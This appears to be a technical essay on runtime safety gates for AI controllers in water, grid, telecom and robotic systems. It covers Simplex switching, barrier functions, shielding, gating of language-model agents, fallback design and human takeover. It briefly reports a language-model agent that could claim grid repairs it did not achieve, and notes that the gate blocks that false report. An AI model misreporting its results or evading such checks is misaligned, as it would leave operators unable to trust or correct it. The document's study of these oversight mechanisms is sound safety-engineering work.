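Proving a fallback safe in advance is hard if it is at all sophisticated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check during operation. The gate always stores a plan that it has already found to be safe, and each cycle proceeds as follows:

1. The AI controller proposes a command.
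2. The fallback builds a plan that starts with that command and ends in a condition the plant can hold indefinitely.
3. The gate simulates the plan. If the plant stays safe throughout, the new plan replaces the stored one. If it does not, or if the simulation takes too long, the gate keeps the stored plan.
4. The plant executes the first command of the stored plan, and the gate removes that command from the plan.

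With the tank at 8.4 metres, the AI might propose leaving the inlet open for another minute. The fallback would then close the inlet and keep it closed. In simulation, the level peaks at 9.9 metres, so the gate accepts the plan. With the tank at 8.7 metres, the same plan would peak at 10.2 metres, so the gate rejects it. The next step in the plan stored a minute earlier is to close the inlet, which the gate's previous check has already shown to be safe.

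The plant stays safe even if both the AI and the fallback produce nonsense, because it executes only plans that have passed the gate's check. The proof assumes that the gate works correctly, that its plant model is accurate, and that a safe plan exists at the start. A second theorem, on performance, shows that the AI keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

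The design suits machines that can stop. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but if a water plant keeps its tank's inlet closed to prevent overflow, the town will eventually run out of water. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending such plans in a region where a simple controller is known to be stable. This again requires some proof in advance, but only that the simple controller is stable near one operating point.

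The method allows the fallback itself to use AI. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks that caused a collision when they flew the aircraft directly. When the gate checked the networks' plans, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. A plant that must have a non-AI fallback could instead use a conventional optimiser that engineers trust in practice but cannot prove safe.

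### Control barrier functions

The gate can also alter a command instead of rejecting it. A control barrier function uses the same kind of function *h* as a barrier certificate, but asks whether any available command could keep the plant safe, without fixing which controller supplies it. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, write the plant's motion as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes what the plant does by itself and *g* describes the effect of the command *u*. A command is acceptable if

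*L*<sub>*f*</sub>*h*(*x*) + *L*<sub>*g*</sub>*h*(*x*) *u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which *h* would change without any command, and the second is the change the command causes. The function α determines how quickly the plant may approach the limit. In the usual design, the gate solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the acceptable command closest to the one the AI proposed. If the AI's command already satisfies the inequality, the gate passes it through unchanged.

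Suppose the tank has a faster valve that can set the rate of rise directly. Let *h* be the remaining space, 10 − level, and let α multiply it by 0.25 per minute. The inequality becomes

rate of rise ≤ 0.25 × (10 − level).

At 8 metres the AI can use the full 0.5 metres a minute. The gate reduces any faster command to 0.25 at 9 metres and to 0.1 at 9.6 metres, so the level can approach 10 metres but never pass it.

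This guarantee assumes that the valve responds at once and that the gate acts continuously. With only one decision a minute, it could fail if α were too large. If α were 2 per minute, for example, the gate would permit a rise of 0.4 metres a minute at a level of 9.8 metres, and the tank would overflow before the next decision. The original tank, whose valve takes two minutes to close, would need a different *h* that also accounted for the valve's position.

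### Shielding

Shielding suits plants where the AI chooses from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. Engineers divide the plant's states into a finite number of cases. Before operation, a program works backwards from the unsafe states to find which actions to forbid in each case. During operation, the shield either limits the AI to the permitted actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

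For the original tank, the program could divide the level into half-metre steps. With the inlet open at 9.5 metres, the tank would overflow even if the inlet closed immediately, so no action is safe and the program marks that state as lost. At 9 metres, leaving the inlet open for another minute could lead to the lost state, so the program removes that action, leaving only "close". At 8.5 metres, both actions are still available. This is the same threshold as before, but the program found it by searching through the cases.

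Like other proofs, this one holds only if its model of the plant is accurate. The shield must also round measurements in the safe direction, for example by treating 8.6 metres as 9. Large networks are difficult because the program has to consider so many combinations. Ten tanks with 20 possible levels each have about ten trillion combinations of levels, before counting valves, pumps or demand.

### How the methods limit performance

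All four methods reject some commands that would have been safe, because they must guarantee safety without an exact prediction of how the plant will behave.

| Method | When a proposal fails the check | Main loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | The fallback takes over completely | The AI's whole advantage, until control returns to it |
| Black-box Simplex | The plant follows the stored plan | Safe commands for which the fallback found no safe plan in time |
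| Control barrier function | The plant receives the nearest acceptable command | Speed near the limits, especially with a cautious α |
| Shielding | The AI chooses from the remaining actions | Safe actions lost to rounding |

A better fallback gives the AI more freedom. If the fallback could close the tank's inlet in one minute instead of two, the AI could keep control until the level reached 9 metres. For the same reason, Mehmood and colleagues, in their distributed Simplex paper, design the fallback to move the plant towards safety as quickly as possible and leave all other objectives to the main controller. Al-Eryani adds that the fallback needs more control over the actuators than the AI, because otherwise it may be unable to undo the AI's actions.

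Performance also depends on how developers trained the AI. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps. In one arrangement, the gate replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the AI learned from the replacement. In the other, the AI received a penalty for the unrecoverable action. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. An AI controller trained behind a gate may depend on it heavily unless the training penalized the actions the gate rejected.

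### Tests on microgrids and traffic lights

Damare and colleagues tested their barrier-certificate gate on a microgrid, a small network of generators and loads that can run with or without the main grid. They simulated it in RTDS, which the power industry uses to reproduce a grid's behaviour in real time. The AI controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage of a solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to power. The gate had to keep the voltage within 3 per cent of 480 volts and made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds.

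To see how early the gate would switch, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the gate switched at an average of 492.1 volts, against a limit of 494.4. The voltage would have crossed the limit about three control periods, or nine milliseconds, later, so the gate left very little of the safe range unused.

Such a thin margin requires an accurate model. The researchers derived the certificate from a simpler model in MATLAB and compared it with the RTDS model over 100 runs with the fallback in control. In the configuration used for the switching test, the two models' voltages differed by at most 0.4 volts, well below the 2.3-volt margin. Because both are models, the comparison does not show how far a real inverter would differ from either.

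The neural network also outperformed the fallback. With the microgrid connected to the main grid, it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. Its lead was similar in two configurations without the main grid. The gate never intervened in these runs, perhaps partly because the network's training had included a large penalty for commands that would trigger it. Damare and colleagues then searched for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it propose an unrecoverable command. The search succeeded at most 0.008 per cent of the time, and they report that the gate switched to the fallback in time.

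Each of the three configurations needed its own certificate, a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms. As with the grid proofs described earlier, changing the layout would require a different certificate. The researchers did not test a battery that switched between charging and discharging during a run, because switching changes the equations the certificate depends on.

Distributed Simplex is designed for plants with many controllers and no central one. Each controller has its own gate and fallback, which use measurements from that controller and its neighbours. If two neighbours share a limit, the design splits responsibility for it equally, so each can satisfy its half without knowing what the other will do. Each gate switches to its fallback when *h* is smaller than the most *h* could fall in one control period. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the whole system stays safe if every controller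 follows these rules and starts in a recoverable state. The proof assumes that the controllers are identical and all decide at the same moment.

Their microgrid test simulated only two seconds on a six-bus network with four inverters, cut off from the main grid. Voltages stayed within the test's limits, but those ran from 0.4 per unit below nominal to 0.2 above, much wider than the 5 or 10 per cent that grids commonly allow. Switching between controllers also caused sudden changes in voltage. In place of an AI, the test used a fixed rule that set power to its nominal value. Each limit applied to a single inverter, so the simulation did not test the division of responsibility between neighbours. A separate simulation of 15 robots avoiding collisions did test it, and there the fallbacks were in control for only 2.47 per cent of the time on average.

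*RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a gate on traffic lights in a simulated grid of four intersections with eight entry roads. The AI controller was trained on traffic of 500 vehicles an hour on every entry road, and the fallback changed the lights on a fixed timer. One monitor measured the average speed of all vehicles, and a second ran a short simulation every ten seconds to predict the average speed over the next 100 seconds. The gate switched to the timer if either figure fell below 4 metres per second. It returned control to the AI when both were above 5, but only after at least 60 seconds.

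The test began with almost 17 minutes of the familiar traffic. For the next five minutes, the researchers reduced the flow to 100 vehicles an hour on seven of the eight roads, a pattern they already knew the AI handled poorly. Then the familiar traffic returned for 20 minutes. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

| Controller | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | After its return | Overall |
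|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| AI alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with speed monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| AI with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The AI did badly when traffic was lighter than in its training. With only the speed monitor, the gate repeatedly returned control to the AI as soon as the timer had improved the flow, and the AI then caused another slowdown. The predictive monitor detected the problem earlier and kept the timer in control. Still, the timer alone was faster during the unfamiliar traffic, because both gated versions lost time before switching to it. Over the whole test, the best version was about 5 per cent faster than the timer.

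This evidence is encouraging but limited. Wheatman and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it used one road layout and one kind of unfamiliar traffic. Low average speed is also a failure that develops gradually. They state that their method works only where no single decision can cause a total failure, which excludes commands such as giving green lights to two conflicting roads. A gate for those commands would have to check each one before it took effect.

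### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent may propose a sequence of actions, such as opening a line and then raising a generator's output, and may support the proposal with convincing but invented numbers. In the preprint tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that the model should never calculate physical quantities itself. In their design, the model interprets the request and selects tools, a trusted solver does the calculation, and a gate checks the result against the grid's limits.

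If the agent proposed opening a line, the solver would open that line in the grid model and run a power-flow calculation to find the resulting voltages and line loads. The gate passes the proposal only if every value is within its limits. If the proposal fails, the agent can revise it a limited number of times before the system reports a failure. The cap on attempts also limits the chance that the gate approves an unsafe action, which is called a false admission.

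Rojas and colleagues compared agents of this kind with language models working alone. In one case study, an agent used a conventional optimiser to schedule electric-vehicle charging and matched the optimiser's best answer. The language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy demand unmet. Another agent tried to correct limit violations in 39 cases where a grid had lost equipment. It reduced total violations by 52.3 per cent but fully repaired only 17 cases. The gate cannot improve an agent's proposals, so in the other 22 cases its role is to stop the system from reporting that the repair worked. In these designs the gate controls what a human operator sees. Using the same check to allow or block commands sent directly to a breaker would go a step further.

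A pass from the solver is also weaker than a Simplex proof. An ordinary power-flow calculation describes the grid after it has settled, so it can miss a dangerous voltage swing before then. It also shows only that the new state is in the safe set. For example, the solver would pass a proposal that leaves a neighbouring line at 96 per cent of its rating, but if a generator failed a minute later, the fallback might be unable to relieve the line in time. Operators can catch many such cases by repeating the calculation with each major component out of service in turn. To match the Simplex guarantee, they would also need to show that the fallback could recover from every state the gate admits.

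Telecom decisions often have no equivalent of a power-flow solver. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), an Ericsson preprint, proposes checking more important decisions more thoroughly. The gate scores each proposed action on six dimensions and computes a weighted sum.

| Dimension | Range | Weight | Score for switching off an emergency cell |
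|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the network it affects | 1–4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Type of action, from reading data to shutdown | 0–4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Importance of the service | 1–4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0–2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the action | 0–2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Unusual pattern of recent decisions | 0–2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the total is 4 or less, the gate lets the action proceed and logs it. For totals from 5 to 8, the gate checks the action against fixed limits, such as a range for transmit power. From 9 to 12, an independent validator, which may be another AI model or a set of rules, must approve the action. From 13 upwards, the gate normally requires approval from two of three validators, but actions that affect emergency services need approval from all three.

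In Sharma's example, an energy-saving agent finds a cell with no traffic and proposes switching it off, but the cell is the only one in its area that carries emergency calls. The weighted total is 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, so the proposal goes to three validators. One agrees because the cell is idle, the other two object, and the gate blocks the action.

The example also shows how sensitive the method is, because 13 is the lowest score that requires three validators. If the operator had classed the action as immediately reversible, it would have scored 12 and needed only one validator. If that validator had been the one that agreed, the area would have lost its emergency coverage. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends first calibrating the system in a logging-only mode.

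Some of the gate's defaults are also worrying. A parameter with no defined limits passes the limit check. If too few independent validators are available for a high-scoring decision, the procedure can fall back to a weaker check, although it blocks the most critical actions when no validator responds at all. In fast control loops, the gate checks only fixed limits before execution and looks for unusual patterns afterwards. A plant that relied on such a gate for safety would need it to reject decisions when a limit or validator was missing.

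Sharma states that the framework gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody has yet evaluated it on a network. The score determines how much scrutiny an action receives, and agreement among validators is evidence, not proof, that the action is acceptable. A much simpler rule would protect the emergency cell more reliably. Sharma suggests giving validators constraints such as "never deactivate the last cell serving an emergency slice". If the gate itself applied that constraint to every shutdown command, whatever its score, it would block the shutdown of that cell even if every AI validator approved it.

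## The non-AI fallback controller and the transfer of control

When the gate rejects a command, the fallback controller has to supply the plant with another. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper on drones, assumes that the monitor detects trouble early enough for the fallback to correct it and that engineers can trust the fallback. Whether they can trust it depends on what the fallback is, what equipment it has and how it takes over.

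### What can serve as a fallback

Most plants already have a candidate for the fallback controller, because the system that ran the pumps before the AI controller is often still in place. The table shows how five common types of fallback controller would control a water tank whose level must stay between 2 and 5 metres.

| Fallback | How it would run the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Start the pump below 2.5 m and stop it above 4.5 m | Ignores anything the rules leave out, such as the electricity price |
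| Ladder logic | Apply the same rules, but never start the pump while its inlet valve is closed | Becomes hard to check as conditions accumulate |
| PID loop | Adjust the pump's speed continuously to hold 3.5 m | Can oscillate if badly tuned |
| Conservative optimiser | Plan the day's pumping with a conventional solver and wide margins | Needs a forecast and may not finish in time |
| Manual operation | A person watches the level and switches the pump | Slow, and skills fade without practice |

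Ladder logic is a PLC programming language that looks like a wiring diagram, with each rule drawn as a rung. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) loop computes its command from the error *e*, the difference between the target and the measurement:

*u* = *K*<sub>p</sub>*e* + *K*<sub>i</sub>∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>d</sub> d*e*/d*t*.

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

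A plant can keep several fallbacks in order of preference. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calls this a fallback ladder (unrelated to ladder logic) and gives priority to responses that do not need the failed component. A robot might try a corrected command first, then a controlled slowdown, then a separate brake, then cutting the power. In the waterworks, losing the demand forecast would disable the optimiser, but the rules in the PLC would still work. If the PLC failed too, someone could start the pump by hand.

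Hobbs and colleagues describe two views on how much to verify the backup. One requires extensive verification of the backup and the switching logic. The other, as in Black-box Simplex, assumes nothing about the backup. The first suits most plants better, since engineers can test a two-line pump rule far more thoroughly than an optimiser.

### What the fallback must have

The fallback needs enough authority over the actuators to undo the AI's last action. Suppose the AI can drain the tank by half a metre a minute through a large valve, while the fallback controls only a pump that refills it by a tenth of a metre a minute. The fallback would then need five minutes to replace the water drained in one. No fallback can reverse some actions. A steam turbine may need hours to restart after a shutdown, and water that has left the works with too little chlorine is already on its way to customers.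 The gate should apply a stricter standard to commands for such actions.

The fallback controller also needs current information about the plant's state. A controller that starts only when called may have no record of how long a pump has been running, or that a repair crew has isolated a line. Engineers can avoid this by running the fallback continuously with its output disconnected, which also lets them detect when it has stopped working. If the fallback reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, it will still act on the same error.

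The fallback controller should have its own power supply and computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the plant loses both. Restarting the computer may restore the software, but *Physical AI* distinguishes this from recovering the physical state. A tank with an open inlet keeps filling while its controller reboots. For the same reason, a fallback that depends on a cloud service or a wide-area network is a poor choice.

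Finally, the whole response must take less time than the plant needs to reach a harmful state:

*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>transfer</sub> + *T*<sub>recover</sub> < *T*<sub>harm</sub>.

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides the proof into showing that the monitor samples the plant often enough and showing that recovery finishes within a bounded time. The time available varies widely. A tank whose level is 2.6 metres and falls by 0.3 metres every fifteen minutes reaches its lower limit in half an hour, so a person could act as the fallback. Only an automatic controller could have helped in the microgrid test described earlier, because the voltage would have crossed its limit about nine milliseconds after the switch.

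### When shutting down is not safe

An industrial burner reaches a safe state when its fuel valve closes and the fire goes out, though the owner loses production. Some other plants remain hazardous after shutdown. A nuclear reactor, for example, still produces heat after its chain reaction stops, so its cooling must continue for days.

A power grid has no safe off state comparable to a closed valve. Generation and demand have to match at every moment, so disconnecting a large generator shifts its load to the rest of the grid. Disconnecting everything causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent, and restarting the grid can take days. Shutting down a water network is also dangerous, because when pressure falls, contaminated groundwater can enter through leaks and hydrants may run dry. A telecom operator that shuts down a faulty network also cuts off emergency calls.

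The safe state in these systems is usually a reduced service. Grid operators disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest. The Texas grid operator did this in February 2021 and later said that the system had been less than five minutes from total collapse. A water company can lower the pressure at night or issue a boil-water notice. The fallback therefore has to run the plant for as long as the AI is unavailable, and a cyberattack could make that weeks. During that time it needs to handle ordinary changes in demand, weather and equipment, so a rule that only holds the last setting will soon fail.

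Shutting down one part of the network can still be right. If a pump is about to destroy itself, a safety system should shut it down, provided that the fallback can supply the town using the remaining pumps. Engineers can check this in advance by running the fallback on the plant model with each major component removed in turn.

### How a transfer proceeds

Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and the AI controller has been running it at 62 per cent of full speed. The AI's server then freezes.

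1. The monitor detects the fault. It should look for missing and outdated commands as well as unsafe ones, because a frozen controller may leave its last command in place indefinitely.
2. The switch blocks the AI. It discards any commands still waiting in a queue, so that an old one cannot reach the pump after the transfer.
3. The fallback matches its output to the pump's present speed.
4. The fallback takes over. The PLC checks that the pump is following the new commands and alerts the operator. *Physical AI* warns that an alert alone does not establish safety.
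5. The fallback stays in charge until the plant meets the conditions for returning control.

The third step prevents a sudden change in pump speed when the fallback takes over. Suppose the fallback is a PID loop with a target of 3.5 metres and a gain of 20 percentage points of speed per metre of error. At a level of 3.3 metres, the first term contributes 4 points. If the accumulated term is 40, the loop will set the speed to 44 per cent (ignoring the third term), and the pump, which was running at 62 per cent, will suddenly slow by 18 points. Abrupt changes like this can send a pressure wave through the pipes and break them. The remedy, which engineers call bumpless transfer, is to set the accumulated term to 58 beforehand, so that the loop's first command is also 62 per cent and it adjusts the speed gradually from there.

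Before a transfer, while the AI still runs the pump, the PID loop's own commands have no effect, so a small error can persist for hours and drive the accumulated term to its maximum, a problem called windup. A tracking circuit prevents windup by continually adjusting the term to fit the command the pump actually receives.

Matching the AI's last command is a mistake when that command is dangerous. If the AI has left the pump at full speed with the tank nearly full, a smooth transfer could let the tank overflow. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a preprint on robot control, treats the timing of the switch as an optimisation problem that weighs how recoverable the current state is, how much better the recovery controller would do than the deployed one, and how abrupt the handoff would be. The method also rules out switching at any time after the system has lost its safety certificate,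 even if the system later drifts back into the certified region. In a plant, engineers could limit how fast the fallback changes a command and set a higher limit for emergencies.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) softens the transfer by mixing the two controllers' commands:

*C* = *W*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>AI</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>fallback</sub>.

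Ordinary Simplex changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 in a single step, while this method can change them gradually. But a mixture of two acceptable commands may be unacceptable. If the AI commands a generator to run at 100 megawatts and the fallback commands it to turn off, an equal mixture would be 50 megawatts, which may be too low for the generator to run stably. The gate would have to check the mixed command itself.

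### Returning control without chattering

If the gate returns control as soon as the plant looks safe, the AI may cause the same problem again, as it did in the traffic-light test. Repeated switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out pumps and breakers and can make the plant unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that switching between two controllers can cause growing oscillations even if each is stable by itself. For example, one controller may let a pressure rise briefly before bringing it down. If the gate always switches to the other controller during the rise, the first never gets to bring the pressure down.

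Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds in each direction, is the oldest remedy for repeated switching. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a ventilation damper that opens from 70 to 100 per cent when carbon dioxide exceeds 900 parts per million and stays fully open until the reading falls to 800, a margin of 100. A reading that wavers between 890 and 910 moves the damper only once. The margin protects the damper but does not stop carbon dioxide from rising above 900.

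A dwell time is the minimum time the fallback must stay in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* uses one to ensure that the plant has settled before the other controller returns. Dwell times and hysteresis may matter less when the fallback is well built. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), switching among PID loops worked well in simulation. According to the paper, noisy measurements can cause chattering or even chaotic behaviour for some settings, but good protection against windup usually makes limits on switching unnecessary.

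The return rule can also use the plant's rate of change. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the neural network regains control only when

*h*(*x*) ≥ *mη*|*ḣ*(*x*)|,

where *h* measures the remaining margin, *ḣ* is its rate of change, *η* is the time between checks and *m* is the number of checks for which the margin should last. The plant must also be far enough inside its operating range to stay there for *m* checks.

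The other tank from the previous section was recoverable up to 9 metres, so *h* is the water's distance below that level. If the gate checks once a minute, *m* is 5 and the fallback is lowering the water by 0.3 metres a minute, the required margin is 1.5 metres and the AI can return at 7.5 metres. But the AI could then raise the level by 0.5 metres a minute and use up the margin in three minutes instead of five. A rule that guaranteed five minutes would need a margin of 2.5 metres and keep the AI out until the level fell to 6.5 metres. The paper uses the looser rule because the stricter one might leave the fallback in control for longer than necessary. This is reasonable, because the rule for taking control away from the AI protects the plant no matter when the AI regains control.

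### A latch or a deadline

A latching switch leaves the fallback in control until a person resets it. This prevents rapid switching between the AI and the fallback, and it gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong. But a brief disturbance at midnight could leave the plant on the less efficient fallback until morning.

Latching has a further drawback when the AI can adapt to faults. The preprint *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a learned controller that infers which actuator has failed and compensates for it. In a spacecraft simulator, it recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction, within the range of faults used in training. A conventional controller that did not allow for faults recovered from none. The spacecraft may briefly look out of control while such a controller identifies the fault, and a latching shield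 that intervenes then can prevent a recovery that would have succeeded.

Shojaei replaces the latch with a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the learned controller a limited time to recover before the shield intervenes. In the simulations, the learned controller kept control 94.5 per cent of the time, and the shield still caught cases where the controller failed to recover.

The certificate uses split conformal prediction, a standard method for turning past results into a limit with a known error rate. Suppose engineers record how long recovery takes in 99 simulated faults and sort the times. If the 95th shortest is 40 seconds, a new recovery from the same range of conditions has at least a 95 per cent chance of taking 40 seconds or less. The shield can therefore wait 40 seconds before taking over.

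The calculation shows how long recovery usually takes, but not whether the plant can safely wait that long. The 40-second deadline is safe only if the fallback could still rescue the plant at that point. The fallback can therefore wait only until the deadline or until the plant reaches the edge of the recoverable set, whichever comes first. The deadline may also be wrong for unfamiliar faults. Outside its original training range, even a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57 to 67 per cent of cases.

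A plant could use both approaches. If demand pushes the tank close to its limit while the AI is behaving normally, control can return automatically. If the AI sends impossible values, misses repeated deadlines or loses its verified status, the switch should latch until an engineer has found the cause. Several automatic transfers within an hour could also trigger the latch.

### What redundancy buys

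An operator who worries that the fallback itself might fail can install two. Suppose each has a probability of 0.001 of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. But the two controllers may share a power supply, a software bug or a technician who calibrates both incorrectly. A single cause that disables several supposedly redundant components is called a common-cause failure. If *β* is the fraction of each controller's failures that come from such causes, the probability of losing both is approximately

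*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

With *β* at 5 per cent, the first term is 50 in a million and the second about 0.9, for a total of about 51 in a million. Redundancy still makes the plant about 20 times safer than a single controller, but the total is about 51 times the figure given by simple multiplication.

| Arrangement | All controllers fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| One controller, *p* = 0.001 | 1,000 |
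| Two, independent | 1 |
| Two, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three, 5% of failures shared by all | 50 |
| Two, 1% of failures shared | 11 |

A third controller adds almost no reliability, because it does not remove the causes of failure that all the controllers share. Reducing the fraction of failures with a shared cause from 5 to 1 per cent makes it almost five times less likely that the controllers fail together. Money is therefore better spent on separate power supplies, sensors, maintenance schedules and suppliers than on a third controller.

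In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently avoid shared bugs. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program was for a simple missile-defence system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

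Individually, six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had worked separately but tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

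The programmers were students working from an exercise specification, so the tenfold excess does not transfer to a professional control system. But the experiment refutes the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Using different programs still helps, since most failures in the experiment affected only one of them. In a plant, a separately written fallback helps more if it also solves an easier problem. A rule that starts the pump at 2.5 metres avoids many of the difficult cases that an optimiser and an AI controller would both have to handle. But it cannot correct a mistake in the specification. If the engineers wrote down the wrong minimum level, the gate and the fallback will both enforce it.

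### Two systems that engineers have built

In August 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind described an AI controller that ran the cooling at some of Google's data centres. An earlier system had recommended actions for people to carry out. The new one collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent the actions it chose from the cloud to the data centre.

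Google's AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and the cloud software checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control would return smoothly to the site's existing rules. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

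Google reported that energy savings, measured against a historical baseline, rose from about 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent after roughly nine months. Its public account did not include how often the local system rejected an instruction or how well transfers of control worked, so the evidence for the fallback is much weaker than the evidence for the savings.

Later trials have reported smaller gains. In work by DeepMind and Google with a building-controls company, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial facilities and measured savings of about 9 and 13 per cent against the existing controllers. Meta reported in 2024 that a pilot in one data-centre region had cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent. These figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. In all three cases,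 the existing rule-based controllers were competent, which made them credible fallbacks.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe the switch in much more detail in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. They ran a neural controller and a safe controller on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small layer of software that divides a computer's processors, memory and devices between isolated systems. The neural network ran under ordinary Linux and could only send proposals to the safe side, which contained the fallback and the monitor and had sole access to the motors.

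Their first machine was an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm must keep upright. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. The researchers used a model of the pendulum under the fallback to calculate an instability index. The index was near 0 when the pole was balanced and reached 1 at the edge of the region from which they expected the fallback to recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 or when the neural network failed to send a fresh command. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1. In one test, a push led the network to drive the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

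In 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange with the neural network took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds. The slowest was only 24 microseconds under the 4-millisecond limit, and 10,000 control cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, so an exchange could well exceed the limit in a longer run. The design handles a late command by transferring control to the fallback, but frequent transfers would reduce the benefit of the network. The monitor also checked only the present state, without the one-step prediction described earlier. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires this prediction. They omitted it because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw a failure from leaving it out.

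The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor. Its fallback limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when the rover was closer. At the closest range it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could resume. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. During a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the fallback reduced the speed on the bends, and the rover finished without a collision or an emergency stop.

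These tests on physical machines are stronger evidence than much of the literature offers, but they are demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate. The simulated attack changed a number that the researchers had made available for the purpose and did not try to break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that sells the hypervisor and either work for it or sit on its board. The design also cannot remove one common cause of failure, because both controllers stop if the chip or its power supply fails. The researchers used one chip because vehicles and drones have little room or power to spare. A pumping station seldom has that constraint and could put the fallback on a separate PLC.

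### People as the fallback

Manual operation is the last resort in most plants, and automation tends to make operators worse at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who mainly watch an automatic system get little practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest.

Evidence from aviation suggests that cognitive skills fade before manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control remained largely intact. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. A control-room operator may likewise remember how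 to start a pump but struggle to judge which one to start.

A more recent example, from medicine, involves AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but the result is still a reason not to assume that experienced staff keep their skills.

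Operators also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control of an automated car in situations that were not urgent. Drivers who had only been watching the road took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6.1, but the slowest needed more than 25. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after resuming control. Control-room work is too different for these figures to apply directly, and an operator who must first understand a regional grid may need many minutes. Designers should plan for the slowest competent operator and for the time until the plant is stable, since the average time to the first action can be misleadingly short.

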